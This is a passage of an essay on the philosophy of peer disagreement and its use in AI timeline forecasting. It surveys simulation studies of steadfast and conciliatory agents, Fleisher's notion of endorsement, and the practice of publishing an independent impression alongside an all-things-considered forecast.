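Here τ is the true value, and the noise is a random error drawn separately for each agent in each round. An agent listens only to those whose opinions are within ε of its own, and α is the weight it gives to opinions rather than to the new reading.

Douven's steadfast agents have ε = 0 and α = 0.5, so they ignore everyone else and give equal weight to their previous opinion and the new reading. The conciliatory agents have ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Steadfast groups quickly got moderately close to the truth but then stopped improving. Conciliatory groups took longer and ended up closer.

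The rule is simple enough that we can work out roughly why this happens. Suppose 25 agents start with estimates near 0.35, the true value is 0.75, and readings are off by up to 0.2 in either direction. The table assumes that agents who listen to others have estimates close enough to average with the whole group.

| Do agents listen to others? | α | Rounds until the group's average is expected to be within 0.05 of the truth | Typical error of one agent in the long run |
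|---|---|---|---|
| No (Douven's steadfast agents) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.067 |
| Yes (Douven's conciliatory agents) | 0.9 | 20 | 0.012 |
| No | 0.9 | 20 | 0.026 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 3 | 0.058 |

The agents' speed depends only on α. Douven's conciliatory agents are slow because their α of 0.9 gives their own readings only a tenth of the weight. Listening to others does not in itself slow them down. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025) object that the literature on peer disagreement gives little reason to choose these values of α. A scientist who followed the 0.9 rule would barely use the results of their own research. When they reran the simulation with α at 0.5 for both groups, the conciliatory agents were at least as accurate, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy disappeared.

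They also object that the agents give every new reading the same weight, no matter how many they have already seen. An agent who starts at 0.5 and gets readings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 ends up at 0.7, although the four readings average 0.6. Agents who remembered earlier readings still showed Douven's trade-off, but the difference in accuracy was smaller.

A further problem is that the agents average their estimates, whereas most epistemologists use "conciliation" to mean changing one's confidence in a claim. In Douven and Kelp's example, one person expects recovery from the 2010 financial crisis to begin in 2012, another expects 2016, and both adopt 2014. The difference matters for timelines. If one forecaster is fairly sure that AGI will arrive around 2030 and another is fairly sure of 2050, averaging the dates gives 2040, which neither considered likely. Averaging their probability distributions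 would leave about half the probability near each date.

Douven and Kelp conclude that nobody can say in advance how peers should respond to disagreement, because some inquiries need a quick answer and others an accurate one. The objection about α removes most of the support for that conclusion. It does not undermine their view that, after a disagreement, peers must recheck their own and each other's evidence and arguments but need not split the difference. Olsson (2020), in *A diachronic perspective on peer disagreement in veritistic social epistemology*, used a different simulation to study the restaurant case and found that conciliating did better than staying steadfast only if the diners kept rechecking their sums.

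Douven's simulation builds on work by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause. They proved that when readings are accurate, a whole group can reach the truth under fairly weak conditions, even if only one member ever looks at the evidence and the rest just average opinions. But if that member's readings were always too high, everyone else's opinions would end up too high as well.

### When beliefs decide what gets tested

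Douven's agents get a reading of the truth in every round, whatever they believe, whereas researchers in Zollman's model learn about a method only if somebody uses it. Justin and colleagues built their simulation on Zollman's model because it let them separately change how agents respond to disagreement and how agents choose what to test.

Justin and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 12 agents choosing between two options that succeed 50.1% and 50.0% of the time, rates the agents don't know. In each round, every agent tries one option 1,000 times and shares the results with the whole group. A run lasts 10,000 rounds and counts as a success if every agent is testing the better option at the end. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

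Each agent keeps a tally of successes and failures for each option, starting from random values between 1 and 250. An agent with 10 successes and 10 failures and an agent with 10,000 of each both estimate a 50% success rate, but new results will change the first agent's estimate far more.

Steadfast agents add everyone's results to their tallies but ignore each other's estimates. They can disagree for a while because they started with different tallies. Suppose two agents began with estimates of 40% and 60% for the same option, each based on a tally of 250. After they have seen the same 10,000 results, their estimates are still about half a percentage point apart. The two options differ by only a tenth of a point, so the agents may well prefer different ones.

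Conciliatory agents also respond to the estimates, in one of two ways. In belief conciliation, they adopt the group's average estimate for each option and stay as certain as before. In resilience conciliation, an idea from the philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, they keep their estimates but become easier to persuade. This could suit a scientist whose colleagues disagree with her in several directions, leaving no obvious way to revise her estimates.

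For example, suppose an agent has counted 1,000 successes in 2,000 trials, and two colleagues have estimates of 45% and 55%. The agent adds up their differences from its own 50%, multiplies the total of 0.1 by 10,000, and removes the resulting 1,000 trials from its tally. Its estimate is still 50%, but is now based on only 1,000 trials. If the next 1,000 trials produce 520 successes, the estimate will rise to 51%, instead of the 50.7% it would have reached with the full tally.

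Justin and colleagues combined each response to disagreement with three rules for choosing what to test.

| Rule | What agents test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | Always the option with the higher estimate | Steadfast groups did significantly better |
| Exploration | The other option 0.5% of the time, otherwise the favourite | Steadfast and conciliatory groups did equally well |
| Inertia | The same option as before, until the other has looked better for 10 rounds | Both did better than under the favourite rule, and steadfast groups did best |

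Under the favourite rule, agents who average their estimates always agree, so they all test the same option. A few unlucky results can then make the whole group drop the better option permanently, as with Zollman's four medical researchers. In a steadfast group, someone whose starting tally favoured the better option may still be testing it, and everyone sees the results. Resilience conciliation does similar harm because agents who are easy to persuade quickly agree.

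Exploration removes the difference because the group never stops testing either option. If ten agents each explore 0.5% of the time, they will try the less popular option about 500 times over 10,000 rounds, for a total of about 500,000 trials, which is usually enough to reveal a mistake. Justin and colleagues kept exploration this rare to keep the problem from being too easy, and groups of most sizes still failed in some runs.

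With inertia, the gap between steadfast and conciliatory groups shrinks as agents wait longer before switching. When groups of ten waited 50 rounds, steadfast groups succeeded 95.7% of the time and conciliatory groups 93.1%. With 1,000 runs each, this gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real but small.

Conciliators who averaged their estimates under the favourite rule also settled faster and less accurately than steadfast agents, the opposite of what Douven found. Agreement in this simulation can cut off evidence about one of the options, whereas in Douven's it doesn't reduce the evidence anyone receives, so averaging only cancels out errors.

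### Rules for belief and rules for inquiry

Groups in the second simulation needed variety in what they tested, and disagreement was one source of it. Philosophers distinguish norms for belief from norms for inquiry, which they sometimes call "zetetic" norms. In the lecture slides *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) sums them up as two questions, "What should I believe?" and "What should I do to achieve scientific goals?" A scientist can think a theory is probably false and still have good reason to work on it, and several incompatible theories can be worth pursuing at the same time.

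Justin and colleagues accuse some defenders of steadfastness of confusing what scientists believe with what they do. For example, Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt studied a dispute among palaeontologists and argued that holding firm leads scientists to look for new evidence and examine existing evidence more closely. Justin and colleagues reply that a scientist who has suspended judgement can do both.

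*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) gives a simple example of how much this distinction can matter. Eight people look for a prize hidden in one of 16 boxes. Each person may open one box and receives a separate clue that names the right box 20% of the time.

| What the eight people do | Chance that someone finds the prize |
|---|---|
| Pool their clues and all open the box named most often | 38% |
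| Ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 50% |
| Each open the box named in their own clue | 83% |
| Pool their clues and open the eight most likely boxes | 86% |

When the eight pool their clues, they have the same beliefs whether they all open one box or spread out, but the chance that at least one of them opens the right box is 48 percentage points higher if they spread out. The most popular box is nearly twice as likely to be right as the box any single clue points to, so each person improves their own chance by switching to it. Yet if just one of the eight switches while the others follow their own clues, the group's chance drops from 83% to 79%.

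Agreeing on the odds is not enough to make people spread out this well. Nakajima also considers searchers who pool their clues and split the prize if several find it, but can't arrange who opens which box. They find it only 60% of the time because they often choose the same box. In Kitcher's example, competition for credit produced a nearly ideal split, but the researchers could see which method everyone else had chosen. The advantage of spreading out also depends on the clues being weak, because with many searchers and reliable clues, the most popular box would almost always be right.

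Šešelja (2025), in *Inquisitive Values, Inquisitive Appraisal and the Collective Inquiry*, concludes that funders should find out how widely a field's members are already exploring before encouraging disagreement. Encouraging it can help if the members all work along similar lines, but may be redundant if they are already exploring widely.

### What timeline forecasters could do

Forecasters could conciliate on their probabilities and still fund and test rival models. For example, Ruth might think there is a 10% chance that an AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2031, and Omar might think 40%. If they consider each other peers, they could both use 25% in their plans. Ruth could still maintain a model that assumes steady progress while Omar maintains one in which research either succeeds soon or stalls, and both could publish their models' predictions for the next year.

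Similarly, Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* that conciliation suits a short-term disagreement in which nobody can gather more evidence, such as two friends disagreeing about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. They suggest that steadfastness may be better when people expect to keep investigating, as when two teams study the causes of a rare disease. Forecasters are often in both situations, because they must make decisions now about a question they will study for years.

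Forecasters would also need to share more than dates. Ruth and Omar both have a median of 2036, so conciliating on medians would change nothing, even though they disagree about how AI will develop. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated agents weighing two old theories of combustion. The agents could share what each theory predicted, how strongly they favoured each theory, or both. After the evidence turned against the accepted theory, four of the 24 agents saw it clearly and the other 20 saw only weak signs of it. The 20 fully switched to the better theory within the simulation's 600 rounds only if agents shared how strongly they favoured each theory. Sharing predictions alone made the 20 switch more slowly than sharing nothing, though it modestly improved their predictions.

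In that simulation, the agents with better evidence were right, so the others did well to follow them. The result doesn't show that keeping a rival theory alive helps a community make discoveries, because the agents never chose what to investigate and both theories remained available throughout.

Forecasters can't copy the design of *The Mix Matters* directly. Like Douven's agents, they get most of their evidence regardless of what they believe, so they risk little by conciliating over benchmark results, though they may gain less from it because their errors are correlated. They mainly risk losing evidence from methods that somebody has to build and maintain.

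The time scales also differ greatly. A group that updated its forecasts every quarter would take 2,500 years to complete 10,000 rounds, and more than 12 years to wait 50 rounds before switching methods. Justin and colleagues needed such long runs because their two options were almost equally good. They did not test easier problems, where steadfastness may lose its advantage, as sparse networks did when Rosenstock and colleagues widened the gap in quality between the options.

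Very rare exploration may not be enough either. If 50 forecasters each spent 0.5% of their time exploring, the total would be a quarter of one person's job. An agent in the simulation can produce 1,000 useful results in one visit to the neglected option, but a forecaster who has spent a few weeks on a neglected model may have no results at all. A funder would probably have to pay at least one or two people to work on each method for months.

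Separating belief from inquiry also assumes that people who agree will test a rival model as carefully as someone who believes in it. Douven and Kelp point out that scientists tend to overlook or explain away evidence against their preferred view, so a group with varied opinions is less likely to miss something important. Bio Anchors provides mixed evidence. Hobbhahn, who disagreed with Cotra about algorithmic progress, criticised that part of the model, but Cotra had already pointed out its weakness.

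## Whether the group's gain gives one person a reason to hold firm

Ruth and Omar could share a probability and still maintain rival models. A forecaster who disagrees with everyone around her faces a harder choice. Suppose Lena's median for some AI milestone is 2045, while nine peers who have read and thought about it as much as she has all have medians of about 2029. Lena gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, and each of the nine gives it 70%.

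If she conciliates, how far she moves depends on how many independent forecasts the nine count as. If they worked separately and she weights all ten forecasts equally, her forecast becomes 64%. If they share so many sources that they count as only two forecasts, it becomes 50%, and her median becomes the end of 2031. Suppose the second case holds, and the group will learn more if she doesn't move, because she will look for evidence that nobody else would. Does that gain give her a reason to go on believing 10%?

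### The case for holding firm

In *Persistent disagreement* (2010), the philosopher Catherine Elgin imagines two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out or evolved into later hominids. Their colleagues also disagree about Neanderthal tools, communities and resistance to disease. If Jack set aside every claim that a peer disputes, he would have few premises left to reason from, and if the whole field did so, research would suffer. Elgin concludes that when the evidence is equivocal and both sides are competent, it may be better for the field if each side keeps its position, builds on it and so tests it.

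Elgin thinks people have no direct control over their beliefs, so debating whether to suspend one is like debating whether to be less than six feet tall. She therefore does not conclude that Jack should go on believing his view. People can control acceptance, which is a policy of using a claim as a premise, or as a basis for action, when the aim is to learn something. Her argument gives Lena a reason to keep working from 2045, but no reason to believe it.

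The point about control applies better to gut convictions than to forecasts. Lena may be unable to stop feeling that the milestone is far off, but she can average the probabilities, write down 50% and plan accordingly. Elgin also grants that people can train themselves to be more or less responsive to disagreement, so we can still ask how responsive a forecaster should be.

Lougheed (2019), in *Disagreement and Change of View*, extends the idea to belief itself, arguing that future benefits to inquiry can justify a researcher in keeping a disputed belief. Lougheed had argued in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements* (2018) that people who conciliate lose these benefits, at least in research. The main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who made his students wash their hands before delivering babies. Far fewer of their patients caught childbed fever. Most of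 the profession rejected his explanation, but he kept defending it. Lougheed also cites Galileo, Darwin and a team that spent more than six years trying to publish its claim that 5.6-million-year-old footprints on Crete came from human relatives.

These cases are weak evidence that holding firm is worthwhile. Three of the four concern people who turned out to be right, and in the fourth, scientists haven't settled the origin of the footprints. If 1,000 researchers defied their colleagues and ten were right, historians would mostly write about the ten. Semmelweis also had striking results from his own ward, so his evidence may have justified his confidence, regardless of what medicine later gained from his persistence.

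Lougheed also draws support from the economist Scott Page, who argues that a diverse group of problem-solvers will outperform a group of individually better ones under four conditions. The problem must be hard, everyone must be reasonably able, the group must have more than a handful of members, drawn from a large pool, and for every answer short of the best, someone must be able to see an improvement. These conditions concern how people look at a problem, and none requires anyone to be sure of an answer. Lena could therefore meet them by using a different model, even if she put the probability at 50%.

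The philosophers Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel explain how conviction might help a group. People are good at finding reasons for what they already believe and faults in what they reject. When a group contains both sides, this bias divides the labour, because each side searches hard for evidence in its favour and the group keeps the arguments that survive criticism. Hallsson and Kappel conclude that members can have an epistemic reason to keep their confidence, one concerned with truth and knowledge rather than comfort or career. In *Elgin’s Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay lists experiments spanning several decades in which groups with varied opinions solved problems and made predictions better than uniform ones.

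However, a group of ten with one dissenter divides the search for arguments badly. Suppose each side has equally many undiscovered arguments, and each person finds two a month for their own side. After a month, the group has 18 arguments for 2029 and two for 2045. Lena helps, because without her the group would have none for 2045, but a listener who just counted the arguments would badly misjudge the question.

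Lena would also have trouble applying Hallsson and Kappel's reasoning to herself. If she stays at 10% because biased people search harder, she knows that her estimate is partly due to bias, which is a reason to trust it less.

### The case for following the evidence

In 2007, Christensen anticipated the argument from group benefits. In a passage Kraay quotes, he grants that some inquiry may go best when investigators have "irrationally high levels of confidence in a variety of pet hypotheses", but he denies that this makes the confidence rational.

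If the nine would learn as much from Lena's firmness whether the milestone arrives in 2029 or 2045, then discovering that her firmness helps them should not change her odds between those dates, because she has learned something only about the group, not about AI.

Adam Elga, another conciliationist, would have Lena weight each opinion by how good its holder's judgement is. As Lougheed explains, conciliationists usually add that she must assess that judgement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. She can therefore give the nine less weight because they all use one model, which she could notice without having any view about the date, but not because they expect AI in 2029, which is the point at issue.

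Holding firm also makes her own forecast worse. If the evidence supports 50%, her expected Brier score is 0.41 when she says 10% and 0.25 when she says 50%, so holding firm worsens her score by 0.16. Suppose it improves the other nine members' scores by 0.03 each, or 0.27 in total. The group's total score then improves by 0.11, and someone who cares only about that total would tell her to believe 10%.

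Critics of such trade-offs think a belief shouldn't be judged by the total. In a case that Roderick Firth devised and Selim Berker restated, an atheist scientist can win a grant only by sincerely believing in God. The grant would lead to many new true beliefs, yet the belief in God still seems irrational. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* calls this "epistemic bribery", cites similar cases from Hilary Greaves and Carrie Jenkins, and concludes that the only reasons that count for a belief are those that concern its own accuracy. A funder who paid for research on late timelines only if the researchers sincerely expected them would be offering Lena the same kind of bribe.

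Lena's case differs from the scientist's because her forecast concerns the question the group is investigating, while belief in God has nothing to do with the scientist's research. Kraay points out that holding firm may be her own best way to reach the truth about that question. But she would still be accepting a less accurate belief now in exchange for a better one later, and the critics reject that kind of exchange.

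Jonathan Matheson replies that a person can be justified in believing something at one moment without being justified over a period, and vice versa. On this view, Lena's evidence today can support 50% while the benefits over the next three years support continuing to believe 10%. Matheson's distinction explains why both sides sound reasonable, but Lena must still choose a number for each decision, and her evidence at that moment is the best guide to how it will turn out.

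Kraay suggests that Elgin should defend general rules instead of single acts of firmness, and ask which rule would serve a community best if nearly everyone followed it. This change strengthens the case for conciliation. If everyone followed the rule "keep your first forecast", Lena would stay at 2045, but the nine would stay at 2029 and learn nothing from her. If everyone followed the rule "average your beliefs and divide the work", the group would get better forecasts and keep both models.

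Kraay thinks the strongest objection to Elgin is that nobody can be sure enough that holding firm will help. Lena would have to foresee how it would affect her colleagues, then their colleagues, and eventually the field's progress. Kraay answers that this is too much to ask of anyone, and that even asking her to find past cases sufficiently like her own is too much. But if the group's gain is her reason to hold firm, she needs some grounds for expecting it. She could at least find out how many people are already working on a model like hers.

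### Good reasoners in bad groups

In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks named the "independence thesis", the idea that good individual reasoners may form a group that reasons badly, and poor ones a group that reasons well. (Philosophers also use the name for a different idea, the conciliationists' rule about assessing peers.) For example, people with biases in different directions may reach an unbiased view by pooling their information. If the thesis is correct, the group's gain from Lena's firmness does not show that her firmness is rational, and proof that she ought to conciliate would not show that the group will be better off when she does.

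In *When Conciliation Frustrates the Epistemic Priorities of Groups*, Skipper and Steglich-Petersen identify one way sensible conciliation can harm a group. A group can fail by accepting a false claim or by missing a true one, and it may reasonably care more about avoiding one failure than the other. A jury that convicts only by unanimous vote is trying not to punish the innocent, even if some guilty people go free. A police unit that responds whenever one officer thinks a threat is real is trying not to miss an attack, even if that means frequent false alarms.

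Suppose a grant-maker will close its ten-year programmes only if all ten members of a panel think the milestone is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2031. Five members say 90% and five say 40%, so the programmes stay open. The members then all move to the average, 65%, and the grant-maker closes the programmes, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Skipper and Steglich-Petersen calculate how much protection a group can lose in this way. Suppose ten people are each right 70% of the time, regardless of how confident they are. If a claim is false, the chance that all ten will independently accept it is about six in a million. But if five strongly accept a claim and five weakly reject it, conciliation leads all ten to accept it, even though it is no more likely to be true than false.

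Conciliation can also suppress a warning. Suppose the grant-maker will prepare for early arrival if even one panellist thinks it more likely than not. Nine say 30% and one says 70%, so it prepares. After they average their forecasts, all ten say 34%, and the grant-maker stops preparing.

Skipper and Steglich-Petersen found that these two problems shrink but don't disappear if more confident people are more often right. They suggest letting the members conciliate but having the group combine the judgements they formed from the evidence before considering one another's opinions. They don't know how easily groups could collect such judgements in practice. If groups can collect them, Lena doesn't need to keep believing 10% for the panel's sake, since she only has to remember that number and give it when asked.

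### Endorsing a forecast without believing it

Fleisher describes an attitude that would let Lena advocate and develop the 2045 model without believing it. Ellie, an imaginary entomologist, studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. But few people are working on the theory that the moths use the colours to signal to one another, so she takes it up, publishes arguments for it and answers objections, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

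Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. People who endorse a theory are typically ready to assert it and feel obliged to defend it. They reason from it, plan their research around it and stick with it despite strong contrary evidence. To count as endorsing it, they must not know that it is false, and they must be trying to make inquiry go well. The commitment applies only within a field of research, so Ellie can defend the signalling theory at a conference and bet against it afterwards.

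People shouldn't believe a theory they think is probably false, but they may endorse it. In deciding whether to endorse it, they may consider both the evidence and reasons to think that pursuing it would be fruitful, such as that it is easy to test or that few people are working on it. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* calls reasons of this second kind inquisitive reasons.

Some benefits still don't count as reasons to endorse a theory. If Lena would think better in an office near a good sandwich shop, that is no reason to endorse the theory that people study there, because no research field would recognise it as one. Fleisher compares this to a chess player who moves a rook to reveal an intimidating tattoo. Revealing the tattoo may help the player win, but it isn't a chess reason for the move.

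### Choosing what to endorse

Fleisher uses decision theory to say when an endorsement is rational. A person should endorse the theory a that has the highest expected value:

EV(endorsing a) = sum over all states S of P(S, given that one endorses a) × u(endorsing a in S)

Here S is a way the world might be, P is the person's probability for it, and u measures how good it would be for inquiry to endorse a if the world were that way. Fleisher places five conditions on u. Endorsing a theory must be worth more if the theory is true, more informative theories must be worth at least as much as less informative ones, and nothing may be worth less than a contradiction. The value must also rise in proportion to the person's marginal contribution, meaning how much they add to a project's chance of success by joining it. It must also rise sharply once the person has endorsed the theory, a condition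 Fleisher calls inertia.

Lena's reason to hold firm depends mostly on how much she would add to the group's chance of success. Fleisher imagines one theory with an 80% chance of being true and a rival with 20%. Suppose the fast model behind the 2029 forecasts has the 80% chance and the slow model behind Lena's has the 20%. If n people work on a model, its probability of success is 0.8(1 − e^(−n/2)) for the fast model and 0.2(1 − e^(−n/2)) for the slow one. The table shows how many percentage points Lena would add to the group's chance of success, depending on how the nine others have divided themselves between the models.

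| Others on the slow model | Others on the fast model | Lena adds by joining the slow model | Lena adds by joining the fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

If only marginal contribution counts, Lena should endorse the slow model unless at least four of the others are already working on it, even though she thinks it is only 20% likely to be right. Fleisher doesn't expect researchers to calculate this, and offers the theory as a standard for judging their choices. The calculation also assumes, as Kitcher's did, that people will recognise a successful model.

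Inertia can keep Lena working on the slow model even when she would add more by switching. If four others join her, she would add more than twice as much by moving to the fast model, but she may still stay if her commitment has made the slow one valuable enough. Fleisher includes this condition so that researchers don't abandon an expensive project at the first bad result, but says only that the value becomes much higher, not by how much or for how long. Without a limit, a forecaster could defend a failing model until someone proved it false. Lena could set her own limit by stating in advance which results would make her stop.

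Endorsement may also help with the objection that conciliation, by its own rule, requires its supporters to doubt it. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher replies that they can keep endorsing the theory while philosophers disagree about it. This makes it reasonable for them to keep developing the theory, but it doesn't show how far Lena should trust the theory when she chooses between 10% and 50%.

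### Is it insincere?

The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson objects that endorsement is spineless, since someone could announce a theory in a lecture and admit over drinks to being only 40% confident in it. Jackson and others add that it is insincere to assert what one doesn't believe. Fleisher replies that sincerity means not trying to deceive, and that it doesn't always depend on belief. For example, a host who says "Go home!" while wanting the guest to stay is insincere, even if the host believes the guest will go.

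Fleisher separates two kinds of assertion. When researchers report a result, they expect others to believe it on their word, so they should believe it themselves. When they answer a question that their field is still debating, they expect others to argue with them, and listeners who understand this aren't deceived. In Lena's case, "the slow model overestimated last year's benchmark scores" would be a report, and "the slow model is right" would be an invitation to argue.

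This defence works less well for timelines than for philosophy. Few people plan their careers around a theory of knowledge, but many take a trusted forecaster's median and pass it on. If Lena announces "2045" to start an argument, some readers will adopt it as her considered forecast. Fleisher accepts that such confusion can arise when words reach an unexpected audience, and thinks researchers should manage it by making clear which setting they are speaking in. Lena can avoid most of this confusion by saying that the slow model gives 2045, which is true and which she believes, and by keeping her own forecast separate.

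A listener can also check what Lena believes by proposing a bet. Fleisher holds that bets and policy advice should follow belief, not endorsement. If Lena really gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, she would bet against it at even odds, but if she gave it 50%, she would have no reason to.

### Does it weaken motivation?

People may work less hard for a theory they don't believe. Kraay reports that Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a real dissenter did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The researchers suspected that a devil's advocate can even make a group more rigid, because its members then think they have considered the alternatives. Another team found that real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for evidence that confirmed their views.

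Fleisher could answer that an endorser is more committed than a devil's advocate, who argues a side briefly and then drops it. Ellie chose her theory, stakes years of work on it and wants it to turn out true. But the experiments that Kraay describes did not include people like Ellie, so it is unclear whether she would have the effect of a real dissenter.

Choosing endorsers who already find the theory attractive would help. Fleisher counts this attraction as an inquisitive reason, because it makes a person more diligent and more alert to faults in rival theories. Lena's independent impression was 10%, so she would probably be better at developing the slow model than a colleague who always expected AI by 2029.

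Fleisher also argues that endorsement can withstand contrary evidence better than belief can. If the evidence turns against a theory, someone who works on it only because they believe it should give up the belief, and then has no reason to continue. But if they took up the theory partly because nobody else would, they still have that reason. Fleisher sees this kind of courage in Marshall and Warren's work on the unpopular bacterial theory of ulcers.

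### Who will do the dissenting?

If each member of a group wants someone else to dissent, perhaps nobody will. This is epistemic free riding, in which people benefit from others' inquiry without doing their share of it. It would be a serious problem if dissent required inaccurate beliefs. Lena could improve her expected Brier score by 0.16 by moving to 50%, and hope that someone else would hold firm for the group's benefit. Endorsement removes that temptation, since she can dissent in her work and still hold the most accurate belief she can.

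Building an unfashionable model still takes time and can hurt a forecaster's reputation. Suppose that Lena counts this as a loss of 2 points, and that the 7.9 points she would add are shared equally among the ten forecasters. Her own share is about 0.8, so if she considers only herself, she will leave the job to someone else. If the other nine reason the same way, nobody builds the model and the group misses a net gain of 5.9 points.

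On Fleisher's theory Lena would do the work, because an endorser values the whole 7.9 points. This solves the problem only for people who care about inquiry as much as Ellie does. Kitcher considered a similar solution in 1990 and dismissed it as "redefinition". Fleisher answers that some researchers do have purely epistemic motives, and that a theory of rationality should be able to explain why they are right to act as they do. If Lena isn't one of them, a grant worth slightly more than 1.2 points to her would be enough to get her to do the work.

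Under Fleisher's rule, Lena isn't excused from defending the unpopular view just because somebody else already defends it. In the table above, one other person working on the slow model reduces what she would add to it from 7.9 points to 4.8, which is still eight times what she would add to the fast model. The excuse holds only when four others are working on the slow model.

### What to believe, say and work on

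The positions differ on what Lena should do, and each applies in the same way, with the dates reversed, to someone whose median is 2029 and whose peers' forecasts centre on 2045.

| Position | Believe | Say | Work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Elga | About 50% by the end of 2031 | The same number | Whatever is most useful, since the rule concerns only belief |
| Elgin | No instruction, because belief isn't voluntary | Defend 2045 as the view she accepts, while listening to the others | The slow model, while the evidence is equivocal |
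| Lougheed, Hallsson and Kappel | She may stay at 10% | Argue for 2045 as her belief | Evidence for the slow model and against the fast one |
| Fleisher | Whatever all her evidence supports, so about 50% if conciliation is right | Argue for the slow model in debate, and give her own probability in bets and advice | The slow model, while few others do |

The differences matter most when someone outside the group asks Lena for help, such as a student deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate. Elgin's acceptance is a policy for inquiry, so it doesn't require Lena to answer 10%. Lougheed limits the argument to beliefs held in research and thinks extending it would take much more empirical evidence. But if Lena has kept her own estimate at 10% for the group's sake, she has no other number to give the student, whereas she can say 50% if she has only endorsed the slow model.

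## Reporting one's own impression beside the final forecast

The student deciding on a doctorate needs Lena's final forecast, 50% by the end of 2031, because it takes her peers' views into account. Someone combining all ten forecasts needs her original 10%, because the other nine forecasters will supply their own views. If Lena publishes only the 50%, anyone who averages the ten forecasts counts those nine views twice. She can prevent this by publishing both numbers and labeling them.

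### Where the proposal came from

In 2008 Rolf Nelson, a reader of the group blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they took account of other people's. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, invited suggestions and argued that this earlier opinion is more helpful to know, even for people who side with the majority. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", and the economist Robin Hanson "independent belief" and "first impression".

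According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Independent impression*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that people separate "individual impressions", based only on evidence they had verified themselves, from "beliefs", which also draw on other people's impressions. Hanson liked the idea but asked where the line falls, for example whether someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or someone who vaguely remembers doing so years ago, has an impression or only a belief. Later writers defined impressions more loosely, allowing them to include arguments learned from others.

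The proposal attracted little attention until 2017, when the physician and researcher Gregory Lewis reached it independently. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed to judge. Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%. Beatrice moves to the midpoint, 60%, but Adam stays at 80%. Charlie, who also started at 40%, should average the three original opinions and get 53%. If he uses Beatrice's revised number instead, he gets 60%, because he has taken "one-and-a-half helpings" of Adam's opinion.

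Lewis recommends publishing "credence by my lights" and keeping "credence all things considered" mostly for private use. As with Fleisher's endorsement, a researcher can publish a case against the experts while still believing the experts are probably right. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for unorthodox models but thinks anyone made dictator should implement the consensus policy. But Lewis doubts everyone can work for years on a view they expect to be wrong.

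Claire Zabel, commenting on the EA Forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, preferred that people state both their own impression and their final forecast. If they gave only one, she would rather hear the impression, and she feared that calls for modesty would lead people to publish only the final forecast. Another commenter compared this with "herding" among political pollsters, which makes the average of their polls less accurate.

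*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) recommends that people keep their own impression separate from the belief they reach after considering other people's views, feel free to report their impression when experts disagree with it, and say which of the two they are reporting. Aird's own impression, for example, was that an unrecoverable dystopia might be more likely than human extinction. Few people who had studied such risks agreed, so Aird moved some way towards the more common view and used the resulting belief to choose research and career plans.

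One reader objected to using the final belief for such choices. If people act on their own impressions, a community's work will spread across its members' different views, but if they all act on the same pooled belief, they may all prepare for the most likely scenario. Aird replied that a group can agree on the odds and still divide its work, as Kitcher's chemists could. A comment on *Ingroup deference* goes further, arguing that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities when making decisions, and that the right probability depends on its purpose. The second claim is more convincing than the first. Lena can choose which model to develop by asking where she would add most, but the student can't choose to live in a neglected scenario, and so needs the most accurate odds available.

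### What the second number changes

Suppose A, B and C privately give AGI an 80%, 30% and 10% chance of arriving by 2030. B and C each move halfway to A's number and publish the result. A reader whose own impression is 20% then averages it with the three published numbers.

| Person | Own impression | Published forecast | Share of the published forecast that comes from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | All |
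| B | 30% | 55% | Half |
| C | 10% | 45% | Half |
| Reader | 20% | 50% | Half |

The reader meant to give each person a quarter of the weight but gave A half. If A, B and C had also published their impressions, the reader would have averaged 80%, 30%, 10% and 20% to get 35%.

The error does not shrink as more people join. If the reader publishes 50% and a fifth person averages the four published forecasts with a fresh impression, A's impression still has half the weight. The same is true for the sixth person and the twentieth, when equal weighting would give A only 5%. The error can also favor C. If A and B had moved halfway to C, C's impression would have had half the weight and the reader would have arrived at 24%.

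Another commenter on Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, each announcing a mix of the crowd's average so far and their own reading. Individuals did best when the crowd's average made up about 78% of the mix, but the crowd then took much longer to reach the true weight. If ten people have independent readings, and everyone after the first uses a mix that is 80% crowd average, the average of their announcements is only about as precise as the average of two independent readings. If they also announced their own readings, anyone could average all ten.

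B could convey the same information without publishing a second number by saying "55%, after moving halfway to A". The reader could then double 55 and subtract A's 80 to recover B's own 30%. This only works if B gives the weight as well as A's name.

### Saying whom one defers to

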